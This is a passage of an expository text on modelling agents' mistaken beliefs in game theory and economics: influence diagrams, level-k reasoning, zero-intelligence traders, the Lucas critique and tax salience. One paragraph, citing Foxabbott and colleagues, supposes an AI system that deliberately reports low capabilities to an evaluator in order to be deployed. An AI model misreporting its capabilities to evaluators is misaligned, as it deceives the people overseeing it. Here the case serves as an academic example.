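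Milch and Koller (2000), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, use such a diagram to predict what somebody else will do. They solve it for the best choice in each situation the decision-maker might face, working backwards from the last decision. They then replace each decision with a chance event that produces the best choice with certainty. The result is an ordinary network of probabilities, which an observer can use to reason from actions back to their causes. For example, a third grower who sees Ben heading for the village can conclude that the fair is off, since Ben would otherwise have gone to the town.

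This method assumes a common prior and a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent Ann's mistaken certainty or let her and Ben respond to each other. Gal and Pfeffer's networks of influence diagrams can do both. Each *block* in a network is a complete influence diagram for several agents, and represents either the real situation or some agent's view of it. For each decision, the network records which block each agent thinks the decision-maker is using, with probabilities if the agent is unsure.

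For Ann and Ben, we can use three blocks. The top block describes the real situation, where the fair is off. In a second block the fair is on and both growers know it, and in a third it is off and both know it. Ann makes her decision using the second block. Suppose that Ben thinks she is using the second block with probability m and the third with probability 1 − m. If he goes to the town, he expects

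2m + 4(1 − m) = 4 − 2m,

compared with 3 in the village. He should choose the village if he thinks it more likely than not that Ann is relying on the old calendar.

Ann has two strategies in the network's top block. Her *best response* is to sell from her farm, but her *actually played* strategy is to go to the town. Other agents choose their own best responses to what they expect her to actually do.

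The same distinction can apply to a mistake that an agent expects to make later. In an example from Gal and Pfeffer, a toothpaste company decides whether to advertise and then whether to increase production. The chance of high sales is 50 per cent without advertising and 70 per cent with it, but the managers know that once they have advertised they will believe it is 90 per cent. Suppose that advertising alone adds 1 to profit, and that extra production adds 10 if sales are high and loses 30 if they are low. After advertising, extra production loses 2 on average, but the managers will expect it to gain 6 and so will choose it. Advertising would therefore leave them 1 worse off on average, so they should not advertise. If they were sure to keep believing the 70 per cent figure, they should advertise, because they would not then increase production.

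### What survives in a single diagram

Gal and Pfeffer prove that a modeller can convert any such network into one multi-agent influence diagram. The conversion copies every block, adds a chance event for what each agent believes about each decision, and links these events according to which block each agent thinks the decision-maker is using. The resulting diagram's size is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of agents. For Ann and Ben, the diagram has six decisions, one for each grower in each of the three blocks.

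Solving this diagram gives the equilibrium of the network, so the diagram preserves the predicted choices and their probabilities. But it doesn't show which of Ann's three decisions is the real one, or which is what Ben thinks she might do. As with the ordinary version of a game with awareness, the modeller would have to go back to the original to work out what would happen if somebody told Ann about the notice.

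A Bayesian game may record only that Ann's type gets a payoff of 4 or 6 in the town, without showing whether she believes there is a fair there or just enjoys the trip. Gal and Pfeffer object that this mixes up beliefs and preferences. Both explanations predict the same choice on Saturday, but telling Ann that the fair is off would change her decision only if she was going because of the fair.

The formalisms differ little in size when there are only two players. The hypergame for Ann and Ben has two tables of four cells, and the Bayesian version has sixteen combinations of types and acts. The difference is much larger if ten growers each choose between two places and each has either seen the notice or not. A Bayesian game written out in full then has 20 types, each with a probability for each of the 512 combinations of the other growers' types, or 10,240 probabilities in all. Each grower's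 payoff table has more than a million entries. If the growers see or miss the notice independently, a diagram can replace the 10,240 probabilities with ten. It can also split each payoff into small parts that depend on only a few growers' choices.

Gal and Pfeffer prove that converting a Bayesian game into a network increases its size at most linearly, while converting a network into a Bayesian game may increase it exponentially. The exponential increase comes from writing out the whole game tree, and they acknowledge that more compact conversions may exist. The saving also depends on the growers seeing the notice independently of one another. If each grower's chance of seeing it depended on which of the others had seen it, the diagram would need large tables too.

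### A tree of beliefs about beliefs

The framework of Foxabbott and colleagues begins with the modeller's influence diagram and attaches each agent's beliefs about which description is correct. Each of those descriptions consists of another diagram and another set of beliefs, so the whole forms a tree. Ann and Ben need only two descriptions if Ben knows about her mistake:

- S₁: there is no fair, Ben is certain of S₁, and Ann is certain of S₂.
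- S₂: there is a fair, and both are certain of S₂.

The two descriptions refer to themselves and each other, so they determine what Ann thinks Ben thinks Ann thinks, and so on without end. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that a modeller can convert this structure into a collection of game trees with beliefs attached, and back again. The conversion preserves every agent's expected utility as that agent sees it, so Nash equilibria survive. The views stay separate throughout, since there is no single diagram for the whole. (Foxabbott and colleagues describe networks of influence diagrams as assuming a common prior, but Gal and Pfeffer explicitly drop that assumption, in an example where two baseball managers may disagree about how fast a runner is.)

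In a Nash equilibrium, Ann can be responding optimally to behaviour she has no reason to expect from Ben. Ben is certain that there is no fair, so what he would do at one doesn't affect the payoff he expects, and an equilibrium can assign him any behaviour there. For example, it can have him avoid the fair and go to the village. Ann would then expect 6 from the town, even though by her own account Ben would be choosing 3 over 5.

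Foxabbott and colleagues therefore propose a solution for trees of limited depth. The modeller fixes some behaviour at the bottom of the tree, works out the best response to it one level up, and repeats this up to the top. In the game as Ann sees it, Ben should go to the fair whatever he expects her to do, and she should go too. The real Ben can foresee this, so he chooses the village.

In the paper's own example, an AI system faces a test of honesty but thinks it is a test of dangerous capabilities. The system believes that the human evaluator learns about its capabilities only from its report and will deploy it only if those capabilities are low, so it always reports low capabilities. The evaluator can actually see the system's capabilities and deploys it only if the report is true. When a highly capable system reports low capabilities, the evaluator therefore rejects it.

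In both examples the behaviour at the bottom of the tree hardly matters, but in rock-paper-scissors it matters a great deal, because each additional step of reasoning changes the best move. If a player's past moves suggest rock, an opponent should reply with paper, but a player who foresees this should switch to scissors, and an opponent who foresees that should play rock.

Gal and Pfeffer built a program that learned, as it played, how many of these steps its opponent was taking. It beat the ten leading programs from the first computer rock-paper-scissors competition, over ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each. The contest was not quite fair, because they limited the other programs to the last 100 rounds of play, though their own looked back only four, and stopped the competition's winner from reverting to equilibrium play when it was losing. The result still shows that modelling an opponent's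 reasoning can be worthwhile, since a program that plays the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average.

### How many steps people take

Rosemarie Nagel studied the same question with people in *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995). In groups of 15 to 18, each person chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closest to two-thirds of the average won a prize. The average cannot be more than 100, so it makes no sense to guess more than about 67. If everybody realises this, it makes no sense to guess more than about 44. Repeating this reasoning leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium.

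Nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium, in the first round. The average guess was about 37, which made the target roughly 25, so a guess of 0 would have lost. Many guesses were close to 33 or 22. When the groups repeated the game, the guesses fell from round to round.

The *level-k* account, which Nagel's paper and work by Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson introduced, explains the two clusters. A level-0 player guesses at random, and so guesses 50 on average. A level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. In a large group, a player at level k guesses

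50 × (2/3)ᵏ,

which is 33 at level 1, 22 at level 2 and 15 at level 3. Each player above level 0 reasons correctly from a false picture, in which everybody else takes exactly one step fewer. Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong proposed a variant in 2004 in which each player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. They found that an average of about 1.5 steps fitted many games.

A single guess near 33 is weak evidence, because people might choose it for other reasons. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford (2006) therefore had people play 16 two-player guessing games, in which each level implies its own list of 16 guesses. Of 88 participants, 43 made exactly the guess predicted by a single rule in at least seven games. Among these, 20 followed level 1, 12 level 2, 3 level 3 and 8 the equilibrium. So many people are very unlikely to have matched these lists by chance, although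 the other 45 participants were harder to classify.

Someone who guesses 22 may be unable to reason further, or may know that the equilibrium is 0 but expect the others to guess 33. Marina Agranov and colleagues (2012) found that people guessed lower numbers when they believed they were playing against graduate students. So at least some of them could reason further than their guesses against ordinary opponents suggested.

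The main criticism of level-k is that the modeller can fit it to almost any result by choosing the level-0 behaviour and each person's level after seeing the result. Random guessing is a natural choice for level-0 behaviour in Nagel's game, but in many games it is much less clear what a naive player would do. Levels also do not seem to be a stable trait. Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber (2015) estimated people's levels in two families of games and found that a person's level in one did not predict their level in the other.

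Defenders reply that a person's level need not be a fixed trait. In Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta's (2016) model, it depends on how the benefit of another step of reasoning compares with the effort it takes, and on what the person believes about the opponent. In their experiments, people reasoned further when more was at stake and when they thought their opponent was more sophisticated. The model explains why levels change and predicts in which direction they will change within a game. It does not predict somebody's level in an unfamiliar game unless the modeller also knows how much effort each step takes there and where that person's reasoning starts.

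## When agents' errors change the outcome the modeller predicts

A modeller can sometimes predict the price of bread without knowing how each shopper decides what to buy. Shoppers' errors can cancel out, or their budgets and the rules of the market can lead to much the same price however they decide. In either case, the modeller can assume that every agent has the correct model and predict the price well, even if no agent has it.

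### Acting as if they had calculated

Milton Friedman made the best-known case for this approach in a 1953 essay. We can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing he knows the relevant mathematics and calculates instantly. He does neither, but he is an expert only if he can reach roughly the same result some other way. Friedman argued that firms similarly behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products and chose the most profitable output. A businessman may say he charges his average cost, but Friedman did not count such statements as a test of the theory.

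Friedman expected firms to behave as if they maximized profits, partly because of a kind of natural selection. A firm may decide by habit or even by chance, but it will grow if its decisions happen to be profitable and shrink if they do not. He thought the theory's long record of successful predictions was even better evidence, though he admitted that this record was hard to document. He also thought a theory may work for one purpose and not another. For example, a theory that predicts firms' prices may not help a court decide whether the firms conspired to fix those prices.

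Some predictions hold even if people are not trying to choose well. One is that people buy less of a good when its price rises, the example Simon took from a 1962 paper by Gary Becker. Suppose each shopper splits $100 at random between bread and everything else, with every split equally likely. On average, shoppers spend $50 on bread, which buys 25 loaves at $2 each but only 12.5 at $4. Some shoppers will buy more bread after the price rises, but with thousands of shoppers the total will almost certainly fall.

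Becker's result gives the direction of the change but not its size. When the price of bread doubles, sales to shoppers who choose at random halve, whereas sales to people who need 25 loaves and plan for it may hardly change. So a modeller estimating the revenue from a bread tax still has to know how people choose.

### Markets of random traders

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much a market depends on its traders' intelligence by replacing the traders with programs that named prices at random. The market was a *double auction*, in which buyers and sellers can name prices at any time and a trade happens when a bid meets an asking price. One kind of program could name any price, while the other was limited to prices at which it would not lose money.

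The researchers measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve. Suppose two buyers value an item at $10 and $6, and two sellers have costs of $2 and $8. The largest possible total gain is $8, when only the $10 buyer and the $2 seller trade. If the $10 buyer instead trades with the $8 seller, and the $6 buyer with the $2 seller, the total gain is $6 and efficiency is 75 per cent.

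*An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the average efficiency in Gode and Sunder's five markets, in per cent:

| Traders | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 | Market 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 90.0 | 90.0 | 76.7 | 48.8 | 86.0 |
| Random, no losses | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.0 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
| People | 99.7 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 90.2 |

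Random traders who could not lose money did about as well as people, and in the fifth market they did better. Buyers with high values can bid more and sellers with low costs can ask for less, so they tend to trade early, and their trades have the most to gain. In the example with four traders, efficiency cannot fall below 75 per cent if everyone refuses losses and trading continues until no profitable trade is left. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure and not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning.

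Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute this conclusion. They argue that no market could impose the ban on losses, which Gode and Sunder describe as a budget constraint set by the market. The organisers would have to find out what the item was worth to each buyer and confiscate any money above that amount. Refusing to trade at a loss is a basic form of rationality, and in the fourth market it accounts for the difference between 48.8 and 98.2 per cent efficiency. The objection seems right, but the experiment still shows that very little rationality can be enough for high efficiency. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* adds that the result depends crucially on a trading rule that others had overlooked, under which each trade cancels all outstanding bids and offers.

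Random traders are a much poorer guide to prices. In Gjerstad and Shachat's comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for random traders, 1.70 for people, and 1.74 for programs that learned which prices others were likely to accept. The average price may also be wrong. If every seller has a cost of $5 and there are more sellers than buyers, the equilibrium price is $5. Random sellers who refuse losses never sell below $5 and often sell above it, so the average price is too high. *Time Matters* (2021) gives a flat supply curve like this one as a case in which Dave Cliff found that zero intelligence was not enough.

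*Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (2021) notes that the random programs' individual profits were further from the equilibrium profits than people's were. A modeller could therefore use random traders to predict the total gains from such a market, but not who would receive them.

### Do mistaken traders lose their money?

Friedman's argument about natural selection has a precise version for financial markets. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) find that having more accurate beliefs than other traders helps a trader survive if markets are *complete*, meaning that traders can bet on every event that matters.

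Suppose Clara and Dan start with equal wealth and bet on whether each season will be wet. Half of all seasons are wet. Clara knows this, but Dan thinks the chance is 60 per cent. If both have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, each divides their savings between the two bets in proportion to how likely they think each outcome is. A wet season then multiplies Dan's wealth relative to Clara's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and a dry one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. One wet season and one dry season together multiply it by 0.96, so after a hundred seasons, half of them wet, Dan has only 13 per cent as much as Clara. The market's implied probability of a wet season is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it approaches Clara's 50 per cent.

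The result changes if Dan is more patient, for example if his discount factor is 0.98 and Clara's is 0.95. Each season he gains about 3 per cent on her by saving more and loses about 2 per cent by betting badly. In the long run Dan owns almost everything, and the market's implied probability approaches his mistaken 60 per cent.

Blume and Easley prove that discount factors and beliefs alone determine which traders survive whenever the outcome is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. If all traders are equally patient, those who learn by Bayes' rule and whose candidate hypotheses include the truth have the advantage, and among them, those with fewer quantities to estimate do better.

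These conclusions can fail if markets are incomplete. For example, suppose nobody can bet on the weather and the only way to save is to buy shares in an orchard. A trader who expects unrealistically large harvests may save more than a trader with correct beliefs, and so end up owning more of the orchard. Whether that happens depends on the trader's utility function, which has no effect on survival in Blume and Easley's complete markets. Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that markets eliminate the influence of poor forecasters if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result does not extend much further.

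Selection can also favour strategies that are bad for the market as a whole. In a 1990 tournament for trading programs, the winner waited while others negotiated, then took the deal once the bid and asking price were close. The organisers later increased the share of more profitable programs. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* recounts that the winning strategy did well in a mixed population, but efficiency was low when most traders used it because it depended on others to negotiate.

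### What market data can show

Simon had a broader objection to Friedman than the one about air resistance. He argued that we need not judge theories of decision-making only by their predictions about markets, because we can watch people decide, second by second if necessary, and standard theory makes predictions about that too. He also remarked that economists who insist that businessmen maximise accept theories that are merely good enough. Becker's result is a reason to discount some of the successful predictions that Friedman relied on.

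Simon thought that some facts about whole economies were easier to explain without maximisation. One is that larger companies pay their chief executives more. Suppose that each manager supervises five people and that custom sets the manager's pay at 1.5 times theirs. A company five times as large has one more level of management, so its chief executive earns 50 per cent more. Economists who derived the relationship from profit maximisation had to make special assumptions about how managerial ability varies.

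He accepted that the standard theory might work, with some patching, for economies that are fairly stable and close to competitive equilibrium. He thought it much less suitable where people face serious uncertainty or have to outguess each other.

### Small losses with large effects

George Akerlof and Janet Yellen argued in 1985 that, even in a stable economy, an error can be too small for the agent who makes it to notice and still matter to everyone else. They called behaviour *near-rational* if changing it would bring the agent only a very small gain.

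Let v(x, s) be an agent's payoff from action x in circumstances s. Suppose that s changes by a small amount ε, which changes the best action by kε, but the agent keeps to the old action. At the new best action, a small change in x makes almost no difference to the payoff, because the slope of v is zero there. The agent's loss is therefore approximately

½ · |vₓₓ| · (kε)²,

where vₓₓ measures how sharply the payoff curves around its maximum. If a share n of agents behave like this, the average action differs from the best one by nkε. The loss is proportional to ε² (it is *second-order*), while the change in the average is proportional to ε (it is *first-order*). When ε is small, ε² is much smaller still.

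Suppose a firm has no costs and sells 100 − p units at price p. Its profit is highest at a price of 50, where it sells 50 units and earns 2,500. Demand then rises by either 2 or 10 units at every price.

| Increase in demand | Best price | Profit at best price | Profit at old price | Sales at best price | Sales at old price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 2,601 | 2,600 | 51 | 52 |
| 10 | 55 | 3,025 | 3,000 | 55 | 60 |

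After the smaller increase, a firm that keeps its old price loses only 1, or about 0.04 per cent of its profit, but its sales rise by 2 units instead of 1. If all such firms keep their prices, a modeller who assumes that they adjust will predict only half the actual rise in output. The larger increase is five times as big, and it makes the prediction error five times as large and the firm's loss 25 times as large.

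Natural selection does little to correct an error like this, because a firm that gives up 0.04 per cent of its profit is unlikely to fail. The firm may even be right to keep its old price, if working out the new one would cost more than 1. Selection also does little to correct small errors in betting. If Dan had thought the chance of a wet season was 55 per cent, he would have fallen behind Clara at a quarter of the rate, and his wealth would have taken about 460 seasons to fall to a tenth of hers.

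The effect on other people can be large too. Keeping the price at 50 instead of 51 costs the firm 1 but is worth 51.5 to its customers, because the firm's price is far above its costs and customers value an extra unit much more than it costs to make. If price initially equalled cost, the effect on total welfare would also be second-order.

Akerlof and Yellen's argument holds only if agents start close to their best action and payoffs change smoothly. Payoffs don't change smoothly at a deadline, for example, where somebody who is a minute late may lose everything. The errors must also be mostly in the same direction, as they are when many firms overlook the same news. The same condition applies to the forecast errors of Muth's producers.

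### Following the others or offsetting them

The firms in this example do not affect each other. John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman, in papers of 1985 and 1989, asked what happens when the agents who do adjust have to take account of those who do not. Suppose that each agent's best action is

x = c + bA,

where A is the average action. If b is positive, actions are *strategic complements*, so an agent should do more when others do more. If b is negative, they are *strategic substitutes*, and an agent should do less when others do more. If everybody responds correctly, the average is c/(1 − b).

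Let b = 0.5 and let c rise from 10 to 12. The average should rise from 20 to 24. But suppose that half the agents stay at 20 and the other half know this. The average is then

A = ½ × 20 + ½ × (12 + 0.5A),

so A = 21.33. It has made only a third of its full move, although half the agents adjusted. Those who adjusted chose 22.67 instead of 24, because they wanted to stay close to the others.

With b = −0.5, the average would rise from 6.67 to 8 if every agent adjusted. If half the agents stay at 6.67, the average rises to 7.47, which is 60 per cent of the full move. The agents who adjust choose 8.27 instead of 8, which partly offsets the others' failure to adjust.

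In general, if a share n of agents do not adjust, the average makes this fraction of its full move:

(1 − n)(1 − b) / [1 − (1 − n)b].

| Share who do not adjust | b = −0.5 | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 90% | 82% | 47% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 33% | 9% |

With strong complements, a few agents who do not adjust can therefore hold back everyone else. They also reduce one another's losses from not adjusting. If an agent's loss is half the squared distance between its action and the best one, staying at 20 when b = 0.5 gives a loss of 8 if everybody else adjusts, but only 3.6 if half of them do not. With b = −0.5, the loss instead rises from 0.9 to 1.3.

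Muth's crop market is a case of substitutes, because a grower who expects the others to plant too much should plant less. Nagel's guessing game is a case of complements with b = 2/3, which helps explain why the average guess was so far from equilibrium even though some players could probably have worked it out. *Irrationality Proofness* (2013) makes the related point that rational agents usually gain from the presence of irrational ones in competitive markets but need not gain in games.

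This assumes that the agents who adjust know how many others will not. If they wrongly expected everybody to adjust, they would choose 24 when b = 0.5 and 8 when b = −0.5, and in both cases the average would move exactly half as far as it would if everybody did adjust. The modeller therefore has to specify what the agents who adjust believe about the others, as well as which agents make the error.

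Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran compared complements and substitutes in an experiment published in 2008. Participants set prices before and after a change in the money supply that they knew was coming. With substitutes, prices reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly, and participants' expectations about prices soon became accurate. With complements, prices adjusted very slowly, expectations were also slow to change, and participants lost a relatively large amount of real income during the adjustment.

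The formula for the best action suggests one reason for this difference. Suppose that the equilibrium average falls by 10, but everybody expects the average to stay where it was and chooses the best action given that forecast. The actual average will fall by 5 if b = 0.5 and by 15 if b = −0.5. People therefore see a smaller forecast error when b = 0.5, which gives them less reason to reconsider.

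### When a policy changes what people expect

A new policy may change the beliefs that produced agents' past behaviour, as in the earlier example of the money supply. Lucas's critique, published in 1976, therefore applies when a modeller leaves out agents' beliefs and instead measures their behaviour and assumes it will continue.

Suppose some growers, too few to affect the price, plant 5 extra acres for every dollar by which they expect next year's price to exceed its normal level. They know that in the past, on average, 80 per cent of any departure from the normal price has remained a year later. When the price is $10 above normal, they expect it to be $8 above normal next year and plant 40 extra acres. An analyst who looks at the records will find that they plant 4 extra acres for each dollar by which this year's price exceeds its normal level.

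The government then starts buying the crop when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive, so that only 20 per cent of any departure from the normal price remains after a year. If the growers understand the policy, a price $10 above normal now leads them to expect a price $2 above normal a year later and plant 10 extra acres. The analyst's rule still predicts 40. It is wrong because the 4 in the rule was the product of 5, which depends on the growers' costs, and 0.8, the share of a price departure that they expected to remain after a year. The policy lowered that share to 0.2 without changing their costs.

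Lucas's answer was to model the growers' costs and preferences separately from their beliefs, and to derive the beliefs from the new policy by assuming rational expectations. That gives the right prediction if the growers know what the policy does. If they have not heard of it, or do not believe the government will maintain it, they will still plant 40 extra acres, as the analyst's old rule predicts, and the model with rational expectations will be wrong.

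To choose between these predictions, the modeller needs to know the growers' model of prices. The growers may learn from experience, but only within the possibilities they consider. Suppose they are certain that at least half of any departure from the normal price lasts into the next year. After many years of the new policy, they will settle on 50 per cent, the figure closest to the truth that they consider possible, and plant 25 extra acres when the price is $10 above normal. This differs from the prediction under either the old rule or rational expectations. The government's model can also be wrong. It may fit past data perfectly, as in a self-confirming equilibrium, even though those data contain no evidence about a policy that nobody has tried.

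The modeller also needs the true figure of 20 per cent, both to work out what the growers will learn and to calculate their losses from planting too much. If the policy instead left 60 per cent of each departure in place, the growers could learn the correct figure and would eventually plant 30 extra acres, as a modeller who assumed rational expectations would predict.

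## Inferring what agents want and judging what is good for them

A modeller who knows what people want and believe can work out what they will do. Economists who evaluate policies often have to infer what people wanted from what they did instead, before they can judge whether a policy helped.

Eva walks 20 minutes to a noodle restaurant that went out of business last week, passing an open café on the way. An analyst who knows the restaurant has closed, and assumes that Eva knows it too, has to explain why she passed up a meal to go there. If a meal at the café is worth 5 to her, the analyst concludes that she loves walking, because the walk must be worth more than 5.

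A second analyst assumes that she has not heard the news. Suppose that noodles are worth 10 to her, that the walk is a nuisance worth −2, and that she will go without dinner if the restaurant is closed. She will then set out if

10q − 2 > 5,

where q is the probability she gives to the restaurant being open. Any q above 0.7 explains the walk.

One analyst would advise the town council to improve the footpath, and the other would advise it to take down the restaurant's sign. They also disagree about how the evening went. By the second analyst's figures, Eva ended up with −2 when she could have had 5. The second analyst therefore needs two models, one in which the restaurant may be open and one in which it is closed.

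Allowing for random mistakes does not solve this problem. Many programs that infer people's goals use the logit formula, in which better acts are more likely and λ measures how noisy the choice is. With λ = 7, somebody with the second analyst's figures who knew that the restaurant had closed would still walk there 27 per cent of the time, so one wasted walk is weak evidence of anything. But if ten people made the same walk because they all used the same out-of-date map, the analyst would again conclude that people love walking, because ten independent mistakes would have a probability of only about two in a million.

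### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It describes a person by a pair (p, R). The reward function R gives a value to each action in each situation. The *planner* p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all of the person's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. The observer sees only the behaviour, π = p(R).

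They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer could not help. Even then, any reward function fits the behaviour if we choose a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward function is. Here are five explanations of Eva's walk:

| What Eva wants | How she decides |
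|---|---|
| Noodles | Sensibly, but from old information |
| A walk | Sensibly, with the right information |
| To do exactly what she does | Sensibly |
| Nothing | By a fixed routine |
| To avoid doing what she does | By always picking the worst option |

The last three explanations are absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that they cannot be rejected as needlessly complicated. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that describes any pair (p, R) needs only a short extra instruction, "apply p to R", to produce the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. A short instruction also turns a description of the behaviour into each of the last three explanations, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be.

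A modeller cannot even distinguish a goal from its opposite by preferring simpler explanations. If the modeller reverses the reward function in any explanation and makes the planner pursue the reverse of whatever reward function it receives, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The two reversals add very little to the length of the program.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language, because someone could always design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

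People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from watching behaviour, and call these *normative assumptions*. Interpreting an experiment also requires them. If somebody tells Eva that the restaurant has closed and she turns back, the natural conclusion that she wanted noodles assumes that she acts sensibly once she has the facts.

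### When removing an option changes the choice

A fairly weak assumption can be enough to recover some preferences. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, consider somebody who picks the best of the options she notices. Let Γ(S) be the options she notices when S is the full list. They assume that

Γ(S) = Γ(S without y) whenever y is not in Γ(S),

which means that taking away an option she has not noticed does not change what she notices. This is true of a shopper who looks only at the first page of search results, or only at the three cheapest suppliers. It is also true of somebody who weighs the benefits of looking at each option against the effort, unless the list itself tells her something about the options.

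Suppose that Eva chooses pizza from a menu of pizza, salad and curry, but chooses curry when the salad is unavailable. If she had not noticed the salad, removing it would not have changed her choice. She must therefore have noticed it, and since she chose pizza, she prefers pizza to salad. In general, if removing y changes her choice from x to something else, she noticed y and prefers x to y.

If Eva considered every option, as the standard approach assumes, her choices contradict each other, because she chose pizza over curry and then curry over pizza. If her attention is limited, she may like curry best but have overlooked it on the longer menu, or like pizza best but have overlooked it on the shorter one. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept a ranking only if it holds under every such explanation, so they conclude that she prefers pizza to salad but draw no conclusion about where curry ranks.

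An analyst using this method learns about preferences only from choices that look inconsistent. If Eva's choices are consistent, she may have considered every option, but she may also have noticed only the ones she chose, and then her choices would reveal nothing about her preferences.

The assumption about attention can also be wrong. On a crowded shelf, removing a product that a shopper has overlooked may help her notice another, and she may switch to it. The analyst would then wrongly infer that she had compared her original choice with the removed product. The theory is false if the inferred preferences form a cycle, but choices that pass this test may still come from someone whose attention works differently.

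### Measured beliefs and trusted choices

An analyst who wants to know what Eva believed can ask her. If she thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the restaurant is open, and acts on that belief, the analyst can infer from her walk that noodles are worth at least (5 + 2)/0.9, or about 7.8, to her. Charles Manski argued in 2004 that economists should measure expectations in this way, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can explain the same choices. Asking her may also change her belief, for example by prompting her to check the opening hours.

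Another approach is to trust the choices people make when they can easily see the relevant facts. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, combined this with a survey of what people knew. Most American shops display prices without sales tax and add the tax at the till. For three weeks in 2006, the researchers gave about 750 cosmetics, hair accessories and deodorants in a Californian supermarket an extra tag showing the price with the 7.375 per cent tax included. They compared sales with those of similar products in the same store and with sales in two other stores.

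A shopper who already took the tax into account would learn nothing from the tags. But sales fell by 2.2 units a week in each product category, from a base of 29, or by 7.6 per cent. A 1 per cent price rise normally reduced sales of these products by about 1.59 per cent, so shoppers who had previously ignored the tax completely would have cut their purchases by 1.59 × 7.375, or 11.7 per cent. The weight that shoppers normally gave to the tax was therefore

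θ = 1 − 7.6/11.7 = 0.35.

They reacted to a 10 per cent tax as they would to a 3.5 per cent price rise.

The tags might have put shoppers off for some other reason, and the experiment covered only three weeks in one store. When the researchers applied the same analysis to thousands of other combinations of products, stores and weeks, about 7 per cent showed a fall in sales at least as large. They therefore also studied beer consumption across American states from 1970 to 2003. The displayed price of beer includes excise tax but not the sales tax that usually also applies. Drinkers responded far more to the excise tax, and the estimated weight on the sales tax was only 0.06, after adjusting for the fact that sales tax also applies to many other goods.

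People can know about a tax when asked and still fail to consider it when they choose what to buy. Chetty and colleagues questioned 91 customers at the supermarket. Three-quarters knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer correctly classified seven of eight products as taxable or not. A modeller who put this knowledge into the agent's model would wrongly predict that tax-inclusive price tags make no difference.

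Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, ran a larger online experiment with 2,998 people from the 45 states with a sales tax. Participants had $20 to spend and said what they would pay for household goods with no tax, with their usual local tax, or with three times that tax. The researchers carried out some of the purchases and posted the goods to the buyers. Participants responded to the usual tax as if it were a quarter of its actual size, and to the tripled tax as if it were just under half its actual size. This fits the idea that people are more attentive when more is at stake, as in models of rational inattention. An earlier experiment had found no significant difference in attention between taxes of 8 and 22 per cent, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect of this size.

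### What an overlooked tax costs

The loss economists attribute to a tax depends on whether they represent this inattention. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and sells for $10, and sales fall by 40 units for each dollar added to the displayed price. The government introduces a $1 tax. The government gains what buyers pay in tax, so the loss to society, called the *excess burden*, comes from people who would have paid more than $10 for the product but no longer buy it.

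| How shoppers treat the $1 tax | Fall in sales | Excess burden |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody counts all of it | 40 | $20 |
| Everybody acts as if it were 25 cents | 10 | $1.25 |
| A quarter count all of it, the rest ignore it | 10 | $5 |

An economist who sees sales fall by 10 and assumes that everybody counted the whole tax will infer that the lost customers valued the product at $10 to $11. Each lost sale then wastes 50 cents on average, for a total of $5. But if everybody acted as if the tax were 25 cents, the lost customers valued the product at no more than $10.25, and the $5 estimate is four times the actual waste.

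If a quarter of shoppers count the whole tax and the rest ignore it, the $5 figure is correct, but the economist's reason for it is wrong. Sales fall by the same amount as when everybody counts 25 cents of the tax, but some people who go without the product value it more than some who buy it. A shopper who counts the tax and values the product at $10.80 does not buy it, while one who ignores the tax and values it at $10.10 does.

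If sales fall by b units per dollar, the tax is t and producers' prices are fixed, the excess burden is approximately

½·b·t²·(E[θ]² + Var[θ]),

where E[θ] is the average weight on the tax among people who are close to indifferent about buying, and Var[θ] is the variance of that weight. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones estimate that the differences between people raise the cost of existing sales taxes by at least 200 per cent, compared with an estimate that uses only the average weight.

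The same inference problem arises here, because a modeller cannot tell from total sales how much the weights vary. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones could put a lower limit on the variation only because they had data on individual purchases and had asked participants to classify their own reactions to the tax.

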